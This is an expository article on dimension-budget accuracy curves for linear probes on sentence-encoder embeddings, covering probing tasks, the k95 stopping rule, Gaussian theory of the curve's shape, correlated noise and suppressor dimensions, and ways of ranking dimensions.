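# Dimension-budget curves: how many embedding dimensions a sentence-encoder probe needs

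## Probes, embedding dimensions and the accuracy curve

A dimension-budget curve plots a small classifier's accuracy against its number of inputs. The inputs are coordinates of a sentence embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a sentence. The classifier predicts a linguistic property of that sentence, such as whether the main verb is in the past tense. Researchers in natural language processing use these curves to find out whether a property is encoded in a few coordinates or spread over hundreds.

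### Sentence encoders and their embeddings

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed length, the sentence embedding. Most current encoders are transformers, which split the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding words. Pooling then combines the token vectors into one. EmbeddingGemma, an open encoder from Google, is a typical recent example. It is a 24-layer transformer that computes 768 numbers per token (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025). It averages the token vectors, then uses two linear maps to expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it to a sentence embedding of 768.

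Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, adapted the transformer BERT to produce sentence embeddings and tried three pooling rules for combining token vectors into one: taking their mean, taking the largest value in each dimension, and using the vector of a special marker token that BERT places before the first word. They made the mean their default. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compares the averaged vector, the marker token's vector and the vector of a random token. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the three lie close together but perform very differently on linguistic tasks. An accuracy curve therefore depends on the pooling rule as well as the encoder.

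A dimension is one coordinate of the embedding. With plain mean pooling, dimension 431 of the sentence embedding is the average of dimension 431 over all the tokens. Linear maps after the pooling, as in EmbeddingGemma, mix the coordinates, so dimension 431 of the sentence embedding no longer corresponds to dimension 431 of the tokens.

Many papers call a dimension a neuron, which can confuse readers because the word has two meanings in the literature, as Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. In the probing tradition, a neuron is any single coordinate of a representation. Some other interpretability researchers use the word only for units inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, just after the nonlinear function.

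### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on frozen embeddings to predict a linguistic property. "Frozen" means that training changes only the probe's weights, not the encoder's. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the original model as f, which produces a representation f_l(x) of the input x at layer l, and the probe as g, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z.

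The usual probe is logistic regression. For a two-way property and a 768-dimensional embedding x it computes a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b,

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training consists of finding the 768 weights w and the offset b. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out sentences, which played no part in the training, because a classifier with hundreds of weights can partly memorise its training examples.

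Belinkov traces the method to two studies of word vectors in 2015; several groups had carried it over to sentence embeddings by 2018. The best-known test set for sentences comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, who built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books. Two of the tasks concern the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Three concern syntax. Here the probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, how deep the parse tree goes, and which sequence of constituents stands at the top of the tree. The remaining five, which Conneau and colleagues call semantic, are

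- the tense of the main verb,
- the number (singular or plural) of the subject,
- the number of the direct object,
- whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one,
- whether someone has reversed the order of two coordinate clauses.

The tasks have balanced classes and controls for shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no target verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot succeed by memorizing particular verbs.

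One of Conneau and colleagues' encoders, a recurrent network trained to translate English into French, scored 89.5 percent on tense and 90.3 percent on subject number, where chance is 50 percent. On the top-constituent task, which has twenty classes, it scored 81.9 percent against a chance level of 5 percent. They concluded that sentence encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties. But the same network with random, untrained weights scored 89.2 percent on tense, and a plain average of ready-made word vectors scored 89.1 percent. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the whole sentence, so an average of the words is nearly enough to identify it. A high score shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but not how it came to be encoded there.

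### From whether to where

The accuracy of a probe that reads the full vector also doesn't show where in the vector a property is encoded. A probe could reach 90 percent because one coordinate separates past from present almost cleanly, or because 500 coordinates each differ slightly between the two. Accuracy doesn't show how much of the representation a property takes up either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but they argue that these figures don't establish which of the two matters more to the representation.

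Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, objected that most earlier work had studied the vector as a whole rather than its individual dimensions. They wanted to know which dimensions matter because this might help people shrink a model by removing the others, or reduce bias by finding the dimensions that carry a sensitive attribute such as gender.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) named two kinds of probing, extrinsic and intrinsic, in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. Extrinsic probing tests only whether a property can be predicted from the representation. Intrinsic probing also examines how the representation encodes the property, and in particular which dimensions correlate with it. Dimension-budget curves are a tool for intrinsic probing, whereas the ten-task study used extrinsic probing.

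In the same paper, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call a property focal if a few dimensions carry most of the readable information about it, and dispersed if many are needed. The difference is one of degree, with no agreed cutoff. They probed word vectors, not sentence vectors, in 36 languages for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions captured most of what their probe could extract, compared with roughly 10 for fastText, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. FastText is therefore the more focal of the two.

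Researchers are still studying this question in new models and for new properties. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) ranks the dimensions of two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, by how much their values differ between categories of sentence. Blicharz and Grunwald looked for the dimensions of BERT that separate human-written from machine-written text. They pooled the 9,216 dimensions of all twelve layers and found 45 to 62, depending on which system had written the text, that their selection method picked consistently. Probes using only those dimensions were 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for probes using all 9,216.

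### How to draw the curve

In principle one could try every set of dimensions and keep the best. There are 294,528 pairs among 768 dimensions, however, and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. The standard procedure avoids the search by putting the dimensions in order once and then moving down the list:

1. Label a collection of sentences for the property, split them into a training part and a held-out part, and compute their embeddings with the frozen encoder.
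2. Train a probe on all the dimensions. Its held-out accuracy is the baseline accuracy.
3. Rank the dimensions by their estimated relevance to the property. There are many ways to do this, and the curve depends on the choice.
4. Keep only the top-ranked dimension, train a new probe on it, and record its held-out accuracy. Repeat with the top two, the top three and so on.
5. Plot accuracy against k, the number of dimensions allowed. This is the accuracy curve.

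Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, follow these steps almost to the letter on mean-pooled embeddings, adding one dimension at a time. They stop once the probe reaches 95 percent of the baseline accuracy. The value of k at that point is k95. Writing A(k) for the accuracy with the top k dimensions and A(all) for the baseline accuracy,

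k95 = the smallest k for which A(k) ≥ 0.95 × A(all).

Stopping rules vary, and dimension counts from different papers are comparable only if the rules match. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) added one percent of the dimensions at each step until accuracy was within a set number of percentage points of the full probe's. Labelling parts of speech from BERT needed 400 of 9,984 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.5 points, and 250 with a tolerance of 2 points. A 95 percent rule is looser than either, because the full probe scored 96.04 percent and the rule would have accepted anything above 91.2 percent.

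Every curve also needs a floor at chance level, the accuracy reachable without the embedding. This is 50 percent for two balanced classes. For unbalanced classes, it is the share of the most common class, which a classifier can reach by always guessing that class. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe for Latin averaged slightly over 65 percent, barely above the 65 percent average from guessing the most common values. Karwa and Singh included a control set of unrelated sentence pairs with no property to find, and the full probe scored 52 percent. Ninety-five percent of that is 49.4 percent, which is below chance, and a single dimension was enough to reach it. The resulting k95 of 1 therefore does not mean that the probe found an extremely focal property.

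### Retraining on a subset or zeroing the rest

The fourth step requires training a new probe at every k. Testing a subset of dimensions takes less compute if you keep the full probe, set the inputs outside the subset to zero, and measure the probe's accuracy. The two methods can give very different accuracies.

Suppose two dimensions are exact copies, with the value 3 for every past-tense sentence and 1 for every present-tense one. A full probe might split the weight between them,

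score = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2,

which gives +1 for past and −1 for present, a perfect separation. Now set x₂ to zero. The scores become −0.5 and −1.5, the probe labels everything as present, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. Yet x₁ alone contains all the information. A probe retrained on it can use x₁ − 2 and is right every time. Zeroing failed here because the full probe's weights and offset assumed that both inputs would be there. Putting in the average value of x₂, which is 2, instead of zero repairs this particular case, and Blicharz and Grunwald use averages for that kind of test.

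Dalvi and colleagues compared zeroing dimensions with retraining the probe on real data. Their probe labelled English words by part of speech from a translation system's internal vectors, and it was 93.5 percent accurate with all dimensions. When they kept the top-ranked tenth of dimensions and zeroed the rest, accuracy fell to 69.8 percent, but a probe retrained on the same tenth reached 89.1 percent. With the bottom tenth, accuracy was 15.8 percent after zeroing and 80.6 percent after retraining, so zeroing alone would make those dimensions look as if they held almost no information about part of speech.

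Zeroing the inputs outside the subset measures how much a trained probe depends on them. Retraining measures how much a new probe can extract from the subset, which is what the accuracy curve shows. Durrani and colleagues zeroed inputs to check that their ranking made sense, and retrained to count how many dimensions a task needs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, calls a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights a k-sparse probe, and the final step of its method is also to retrain on the k chosen dimensions.

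### Reading a curve

This example uses invented numbers. The encoder has 768 dimensions, and the tense task has equal numbers of past and present sentences, so chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Top-ranked dimensions allowed (k) | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 85.0 |
| 5 | 89.5 |
| 7 | 91.0 |
| 8 | 91.4 |
| 20 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 95.6 |
| 768 | 96.0 |

The last row is the baseline accuracy, 96.0 percent. Accuracy rises fastest at the top of the table. The first dimension lifts the probe 21 points above chance, the second adds 9 and the third 5. After that the gains shrink quickly. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 adds less than two points, and the remaining 668 add 0.4 in total. This flat stretch is the plateau, though exactly where it begins is a matter of judgement.

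The threshold for k95 is 0.95 times the baseline, or 91.2. Seven dimensions fall just short of it and eight pass, so k95 is 8, about one percent of the vector. Eight dimensions classify only four more of the 1,000 held-out sentences correctly than seven do, which is one of several reasons not to rely on k95 alone. It is still fair to call tense focal in this encoder, since three dimensions already give 35 of the 46 points between chance and the baseline.

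A dispersed property could have the same baseline. Its curve might start at 54 percent with one dimension, reach 63 with eight and 80 with a hundred, and not pass 91.2 until k = 300. An extrinsic study would report 96 percent for both properties.

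## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

You can derive the whole accuracy curve from a simple enough model of the embedding. The model has two equally likely classes, such as past and present tense. Within each class, every dimension follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, and the means of the two classes in dimension i are d_i apart. The variation within a class, called noise, comes from everything else about the sentences, such as their topic and length.

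Real embeddings are messier than this model. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, whose probe assumes Gaussian classes, plot two fastText dimensions that plainly violate the assumption. But the model shows what shape to expect when nothing unusual is happening, and therefore which shapes need an explanation.

### Accuracy with independent dimensions

Suppose first that the noise in one dimension is independent of the noise in every other. A linear probe with weights w_i computes a score for each sentence. The average scores of the two classes differ by Σ w_i d_i, and within a class the score has standard deviation √(Σ w_i²). The best cutoff lies halfway between the two averages, so the probe makes a mistake only when noise pushes a score more than half the gap in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore

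Φ( Σ w_i d_i / 2√(Σ w_i²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to d_i, which gives

best accuracy = Φ(D/2), with D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k².

No classifier can beat this accuracy under the model. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states the same result as an error rate, Φ(−D/2). A single dimension gives 69.1 percent accuracy when d = 1, 84.1 percent when d = 2, and 93.3 percent when d = 3.

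The squared differences add, so a second dimension helps even if it seems to repeat the first. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example with two independent dimensions that each have d = 2. Together they have D = 2.83, and accuracy rises from 84.1 to 92.1 percent because the two dimensions average two noisy measurements of the same thing.

The correct ranking therefore orders the dimensions by d_i², largest first. Scoring each dimension by itself and sorting the scores gives the best possible set at every k.

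### Three properties with the same baseline

With 768 dimensions and D = 3.5 for the full vector, the baseline accuracy is 96.0 percent. The total D² of 12.25 can be spread over the dimensions in many ways. In the table, the focal property has half of the total in its top dimension, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. For the decaying property, d_i² is proportional to 1/i. The even property has the same d_i, about 0.13, in all 768 dimensions.

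| k | Focal (%) | Decaying (%) | Even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 | 74.3 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 78.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 86.7 | 57.9 |
| 100 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 73.6 |
| 300 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 86.3 |
| 768 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| **k95** | **2** | **42** | **459** |

The decaying property is the hardest to classify. Its first dimension alone takes the probe more than halfway from chance to the baseline, which suggests it is focal, but its curve is still rising slowly at k = 300.

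Even the evenly spread property reaches k95 well before all dimensions are included. The threshold of 91.2 percent corresponds to D = 2.71, which requires only about 60 percent of the total D², though the share depends on the baseline. The last 309 dimensions account for the other 40 percent of the squared separation between the classes but add less than five points of accuracy.

### Why the gains shrink

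All three curves are concave, meaning that each new dimension adds no more accuracy than the one before it. This holds for any correctly ranked property in the model. Sorting puts the largest d_i² first, so D² grows by smaller and smaller steps, or by equal steps if the property is even. Accuracy rises more and more slowly with D², because both the square root and the upper half of Φ flatten, so the gains in accuracy can't grow either.

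Ranking the dimensions wrongly can make the gains grow instead of shrink. Suppose three dimensions have d = 2, 1 and 0.5. Adding them in that order raises accuracy from 50 percent to 84.1, 86.8 and then 87.4 percent. Adding them in reverse raises it to 59.9, 71.2 and then 87.4 percent, so the gains are 9.9, 11.3 and 16.2 points and the curve bends upward.

A late jump in a measured curve therefore suggests a poor ranking or interactions between dimensions that the independent model leaves out. With 1,000 held-out sentences and accuracy near 90 percent, each point has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so a jump of that size or smaller may be noise.

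The argument also relies on the Gaussian model with equal variances, where d_i fully describes a dimension. For other distributions, independence isn't enough for the argument to hold. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) describes a case with three measurements, independent within each class, where the two most accurate individually are not the most accurate pair.

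### Correlated noise

Dimensions of a real embedding are rarely independent. If sentence length affects both dimension 12 and dimension 40, their values will rise and fall together among past-tense sentences and among present-tense ones. This correlation within a class is called noise correlation, and it differs from the correlation over all sentences. Guyon and Elisseeff's two dimensions are independent within each class, but they have a correlation of 0.5 over the whole data set because both have higher means in the same class.

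Let S be the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair. The accuracy formula stays Φ(D/2), but now

D² = d′ S⁻¹ d,

where d is the list of mean differences written as a column and d′ is the same list as a row. For two dimensions with unit variance and noise correlation ρ this works out to

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

If ρ = 0.9 and both dimensions have d = 2, then D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.21 and the accuracy is 84.8 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for either dimension alone. Without the correlation, the pair would reach 92.1 percent. The second dimension is largely redundant because it has nearly the same signal and noise as the first, so averaging the two removes little noise.

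Extending the example to all 768 dimensions, each with d = 2 and every pair correlated at 0.9, gives

D² = 4k / (1 + 0.9(k − 1)),

which never exceeds 4.44 however large k becomes. Accuracy stops at 85.4 percent. Neuroscientists know this ceiling from populations of brain cells. Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that noise lying along the same direction as the signal cannot be averaged away by adding cells, a result that *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* extends to more general kinds of noise. For an accuracy curve the consequence is odd. The k95 of this property is 1, so it looks as focal as a property can be, yet any of the 768 dimensions would have done equally well. A plateau can mean that the remaining dimensions contain nothing about the property, or that they contain the same thing over again.

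If ρ is still 0.9 but the two dimensions have d = 2 and d = 0, the second dimension has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe that uses only this dimension stays at 50 percent accuracy. Adding it to the first dimension gives D² = 4/0.19 = 21.05 and raises accuracy from 84.1 to 98.9 percent.

The best probe here uses the score x₁ − 0.9x₂. If dimension 1 reflects tense plus sentence length, and dimension 2 reflects little except sentence length, subtracting most of dimension 2 removes the length and leaves the tense. Statisticians call a dimension like the second one a suppressor. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyze this two-variable case for a range of methods that assign importance to a classifier's inputs. Most of the methods give the suppressor some importance. Wilming and colleagues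 count this as a fault because the suppressor has no statistical association with the class. It's harder to call it a fault for a dimension budget, because the probe can't get from 84 to 99 percent without that dimension.

Any ranking that scores dimensions one at a time will put the suppressor last or tie it with the useless dimensions. Suppose the other 766 dimensions are independent noise and the suppressor lands at the bottom of the list. The curve would stay at 84 percent from k = 1 to k = 767 and jump to 99 percent at k = 768. Its k95 would be 768, although two dimensions are enough.

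The sum and difference of the two dimensions explain both examples. With ρ = 0.9, the sum x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.8, while the difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 0.2. When both dimensions have d = 2, the classes differ only in the high-variance sum. When one has d = 2 and the other d = 0, the classes also differ by 2 in the low-variance difference, which contributes 20 of the 21.05 units of D². If the correlation is negative, two dimensions with d = 2 complement each other instead of being redundant. With ρ = −0.9, the sum has the low variance, and accuracy exceeds 99.99 percent.

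Choosing dimensions by their individual mean differences can give much lower accuracy than choosing them using their correlations. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) reports simulations with 1,000 dimensions, of which ten had a mean difference of 1 and the other 990 had none. In one setting, every pair of dimensions had a noise correlation of 0.5. Each classifier was trained on 300 examples per class, and the simulation was repeated 100 times. Median accuracy was 74.2 percent when dimensions were first selected by their individual mean differences and a classifier was then trained on those. Adding the dimensions most correlated with the ones already selected raised it to 95.2 percent. A method that chose from all 1,000 dimensions using the correlations reached 98.0 percent. The formula gives similar figures, 75.0 percent for the ten informative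 dimensions alone and 98.7 percent for the full set.

Correlated dimensions can make the curve jump late even under the best possible ranking. Johnson, Stine and Foster (2015), in *Submodularity in Statistics*, construct a regression problem where each variable but one contains part of the signal plus a lot of noise, and the last contains the negative sum of that noise. Adding up all the variables cancels the noise, so the full set predicts the outcome perfectly, but leaving out any one makes the prediction nearly worthless. No ordering of the variables therefore gives a concave curve. They treat diminishing returns and the absence of suppressors as the same condition.

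### Rotating the space

The shape of the curve also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the embedding space replaces every vector x with Rx, where R is a matrix that turns the space without stretching it. A probe with weights Rw then gives every sentence the same score that a probe with weights w gave before the rotation. An unregularized probe, one trained without a penalty on large weights, will therefore have the same baseline accuracy before and after. This also holds with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged, but not with a penalty on their absolute values. D² = d′S⁻¹d is also unchanged, since d becomes Rd and S becomes RSR′.

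Rotation does change the individual coordinates. Guyon and Elisseeff rotate two independent dimensions, each with d = 2, by 45 degrees. One of the new dimensions has d = 2.83 and the other has d = 0, so a probe can now reach 92.1 percent accuracy with one dimension instead of two.

Rotation can also spread a concentrated difference over many dimensions. Suppose a property has d = 3.5 in dimension 1 and zero in the other 767, and all dimensions are independent. One dimension then gives the full 96.0 percent accuracy. Some rotation of the space spreads that difference equally over all 768 coordinates, giving each of them d = 0.126. The curve then matches the "even" column of the table, with 52.5 percent accuracy at one dimension, 73.6 percent at a hundred, and a k95 of 459 instead of 1. The rotation changes neither the information in the vector nor the probe's baseline.

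Whether a property is focal or dispersed therefore depends on the coordinates. In this model, every property with a linear signal is focal in some basis, since you can rotate the space until a single axis lies along the best probe's weights. A curve drawn in the encoder's own coordinates tests whether the encoder aligns the property with its axes. Researchers have also drawn curves in other bases, such as principal components. EmbeddingGemma's final linear maps could likewise change the curves, even if they lose no information.

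### Why a measured curve can fall

The mutual information between a property and a set of dimensions is the amount by which knowing the dimensions reduces uncertainty about the property. It cannot go down when the set grows. Writing Y for the property,

I(Y; X₁…X_k₊₁) = I(Y; X₁…X_k) + I(Y; X_k₊₁ | X₁…X_k),

and the last term, the information that the new dimension adds to what the others already provide, is never negative. The best achievable accuracy can't fall either, because a classifier is free to ignore an input.

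More information doesn't necessarily help a linear probe, though. Guyon and Elisseeff describe an example with two variables, where the class is "same" when both are high or both are low and "different" otherwise. Together the variables determine the class, but no linear rule can use this, so adding them increases the information and leaves the linear probe's curve flat.

Measured accuracy can actually drop, and the most common reason is limited training data. A probe has to estimate its weights, and each extra dimension brings another estimate with its own error. Consider a simple probe that weights each dimension by the mean difference it observes in n training sentences per class. If the dimensions are independent, its accuracy is roughly

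Φ( D² / 2√(D² + 2k/n) ).

If the first dimension carries all of D = 3.5 and the rest are noise, accuracy with 100 training sentences per class falls from 96.0 percent at k = 1 to 87.8 percent at k = 768. With 5,000 per class, it falls only to 95.8 percent. A probe that also has to estimate correlations can do much worse. *Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (2013) recounts Bickel and Levina's 2004 proof that ordinary linear discriminant analysis approaches random guessing when the number of dimensions grows too fast relative to the sample size. Fan and colleagues saw this in simulations, where the standard method with all 1,000 dimensions and 600 training examples was right only about half the time.

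Another reason is that the probe can fit the data badly. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, tested the Gaussian probe on random sets of BERT dimensions and measured normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a property that the probe's predictions remove. The true value lies between 0 and 1. The Gaussian probe averaged −0.15 with 10 dimensions, −1.20 with 50 and −1,067 with all 768, while a linear probe reached 0.78 on the full vector. A negative value means that the probe was so confident in its wrong answers that predicting from class frequencies alone would have been better. Accuracy mostly misses this problem because it ignores confidence, and the Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the other probes.

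Some published curves are constructed so that they cannot fall. For each set of dimensions, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the highest score they found for any of its subsets. The reasoning is sound, since a set must contain at least as much information as any of its subsets, but the resulting curve does not show where the probe began to overfit.

### Finding the best set of k dimensions

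An ideal curve would use the best possible set of dimensions at every k. Sorting by mean difference finds that set when the dimensions are independent Gaussians, but it can fail when they are correlated, even if there are only three. Fan and colleagues give an example with mean differences of 4, 0.5 and 1, where the only correlation is −0.25, between the first and second dimensions. Sorting picks the first and third dimensions, which together have D² = 17, but the first and second have D² = 18.4. The better pair raises accuracy only slightly, from 98.0 to 98.4 percent.

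The obvious fix is greedy selection, which at each step adds the dimension that helps most given the ones already chosen. This accounts for correlation but can still choose a very poor set. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives a regression example with three variables. For one value of the example's parameter, the greedy method starts with the variable that explains 4 percent of the outcome's variance and ends up with a pair that explains 5 percent. The two variables it passed over in the first step explain 100 percent together, but alone one explains 1 percent and the other explains nothing.

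Results about regression also apply to the Gaussian classification model. When the classes are equally common, a linear regression explains a share R² = D²/(D² + 4) of the label's variance, so the set of dimensions with the highest R² also has the highest accuracy.

Finding the most accurate set of k dimensions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of dimensions. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) showed that some pair of Gaussian classes produces any given ordering of the subsets by accuracy, as long as no set ranks below one of its own subsets. You therefore can't be certain which larger set is best from the accuracy of smaller ones, and a method that skips even one set of size k may miss the best one.

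These are worst cases, and greedy selection often does well on real data. Das and Kempe (2011) explain this in *Submodular meets Spectral* with a number γ that compares the gains from adding variables one by one with the gain from adding them all together. Greedy selection achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R². When there are no suppressors, γ is at least 1, which guarantees 63 percent of the optimum. With strong suppressors, γ approaches zero, and so does the guaranteed fraction.

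Greedy selection also takes a lot of computation if every candidate needs a newly trained probe. Choosing the first of 768 dimensions takes 768 probes, the next takes 767, and the first fifty take more than 37,000 in total. To avoid this, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose a Gaussian probe, despite its poor fit in some dimensions. After training once on the full vector, they can get the probe for any subset by picking out the matching entries of the means and covariances.

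## How dimensions are ranked, and how the ranking changes the curve

Ranking methods differ mainly in how much they account for correlation between dimensions. The simplest methods score each dimension by itself. Others rank dimensions by their weights in a probe trained on the full vector, and still others add dimensions one at a time, testing each candidate together with those already chosen. Two methods applied to the same embeddings can produce quite different curves.

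### Scoring dimensions one at a time

The cheapest ranking needs no classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average the vectors of each class, take the difference between the averages, and sort the dimensions by its absolute size. With more than two classes they add up the differences over all pairs of classes,

r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|,

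where q_i(z) is the average of dimension i in class z. They call the method Probeless. It takes one pass through the data and a sort.

The Probeless score ignores how much a dimension varies within each class. Suppose one dimension has a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has a mean difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probeless ranks the first higher, although under the Gaussian model the first alone gives 59.9 percent accuracy and the second alone gives 84.1 percent. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variance between classes by the variance within them. Mutual information, estimated for each dimension separately, can also detect a dimension whose spread differs between the classes even if its mean does not. Karwa and Singh combine several measures into the EDI score.

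### Reading the ranking off a probe's weights

Dalvi and colleagues train a logistic regression probe on the full vector and treat the absolute size of a weight as the relevance of its dimension. Training minimizes

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w_i| + λ₂ Σ w_i²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties on large weights. Statisticians call the combination the elastic net. The penalty on absolute values, also known as L1 or lasso, drives many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep one of several correlated dimensions. The penalty on squares, known as L2 or ridge, spreads the weight among them. If ten dimensions are exact copies, putting a weight of 1 on one of them costs 1 under the squared penalty, while giving each copy 0.1 costs only 0.1.

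That even split distorts the ranking. A lone dimension with a weight of 0.2 outranks each of the ten copies, even if any one copy would separate the classes better. Weights also depend on scale, since a dimension with half the spread needs twice the weight to have the same effect. For such reasons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that rankings based on a probe's performance would be more robust.

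For a two-way property the method amounts to sorting by absolute weight. With more classes the probe has a separate list of weights for each, and Dalvi and colleagues merge them by cumulative weight mass:

1. For each class, sort the dimensions by absolute weight.
2. Pick a small percentage p. For each class, take the top dimensions that together hold p percent of the total absolute weight.
3. Append those that are not yet in the ranking.
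4. Raise p slightly and repeat until it reaches 100.

A class whose weight is concentrated in a few dimensions should contribute only a few at each step, but Antverg and Belinkov observed that the algorithm gave each class an equal number. If one class has ten important dimensions and another has two, the top ten include five for each class, and three of the second class's five are unimportant. They instead ranked dimensions by average absolute weight across classes, which worked better in their early experiments.

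Researchers must choose the strength of the penalties, and baseline accuracy does little to guide them. On English parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues' probe scored 94.0 percent without penalties and 93.7 percent with λ₂ = 0.001, so different amounts of weight-sharing fit the data about equally well. Accuracy is more sensitive to the L1 penalty, falling to 82.8 percent with λ₁ = 0.001. Dalvi and colleagues set both to 0.00001. Weight-based selection is still used. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the lasso across the layers of language models and finds the selected dimensions in many layers, with a concentration in the last.

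### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe fits one multivariate Gaussian to each class v, with its own mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, and classifies a vector x by Bayes' rule:

P(v | x) is proportional to P(v) × N(x; μ_v, Σ_v),

where P(v) is the frequency of the class and N is the Gaussian density. One fit on the full vector supplies the probe for every subset. Because the classes have separate covariances, the boundary between them can curve, which a linear probe's cannot. A Bayesian prior keeps the covariance matrices usable when there are more dimensions than training examples.

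The greedy algorithm scores each candidate dimension by the log-probability that the probe, with that dimension added, assigns to the correct labels of validation data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues keep adding dimensions until they reach 50, even if the log-probability starts to fall, because a dimension can improve accuracy while raising the probability the probe assigns to some wrong labels.

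With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 dimensions this way would require more than 37,000 training runs per property. On one graphics card, Stańczak and colleagues needed several hours to do this for grammatical number in English, compared with minutes or seconds for the Gaussian probe.

The algorithm's speed depends on the Gaussian assumption. Adding an informative dimension that is far from Gaussian can lower the probe's score, in which case the algorithm skips it.

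### One embedding, three rankings

A four-dimensional example in the Gaussian model shows how much the choice of ranking can matter. Dimensions 1 and 2 are near-copies, with mean differences of 2 and 1.9 and a noise correlation of 0.9. Dimension 3 has a mean difference of 1.2. Dimension 4 has none, but its noise correlation with dimension 3 is 0.9, so it is a suppressor. The two pairs are independent of each other, and every dimension has variance 1.

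Sorting by mean difference gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Greedy selection also starts with dimension 1 but leaves its near-copy, dimension 2, until last, giving 1, 3, 4, 2. The best linear probe on all four dimensions has weights proportional to 1.5, 0.5, 6.3 and −5.7, so sorting by absolute weight gives 3, 4, 1, 2.

| k | Mean difference (%) | Greedy (%) | Probe weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 72.6 |
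| 2 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| **k95** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The embedding, the property and the type of probe are the same in all three columns, but k95 is 4, 3 or 2. Ranking by mean difference puts a near-copy second, where it adds little, and the suppressor last. Ranking by weight places the suppressor higher, but the weights come from a probe that uses all four dimensions, so dimension 3 ranks first even though it is a poor choice without dimension 4.

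No ranking of these dimensions is best at every k. The best single dimension is dimension 1, but the best pair is dimensions 3 and 4. A ranking that starts with dimension 1 can't produce that pair, because its top two must include its top one.

### One set of weights for every subset

Stańczak and colleagues wanted a probe that, like the Gaussian one, needs only one training run but does not assume Gaussian classes. At each training step, they draw five random subsets of dimensions, set the inputs outside each subset to zero, and adjust one shared set of weights to predict the property from the remaining inputs. This addresses the problem of zeroing inputs to an ordinary probe, whose weights were trained with every input present. Greedy selection then uses the shared weights.

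In formal terms the subset C is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity over which the model averages. An exact average would have 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so training maximizes a lower bound for each example,

E_q[log P(label, C | x)] + H(q).

Here q is a probability distribution over subsets, and training adjusts it along with the weights. H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when q spreads its probability over many subsets.

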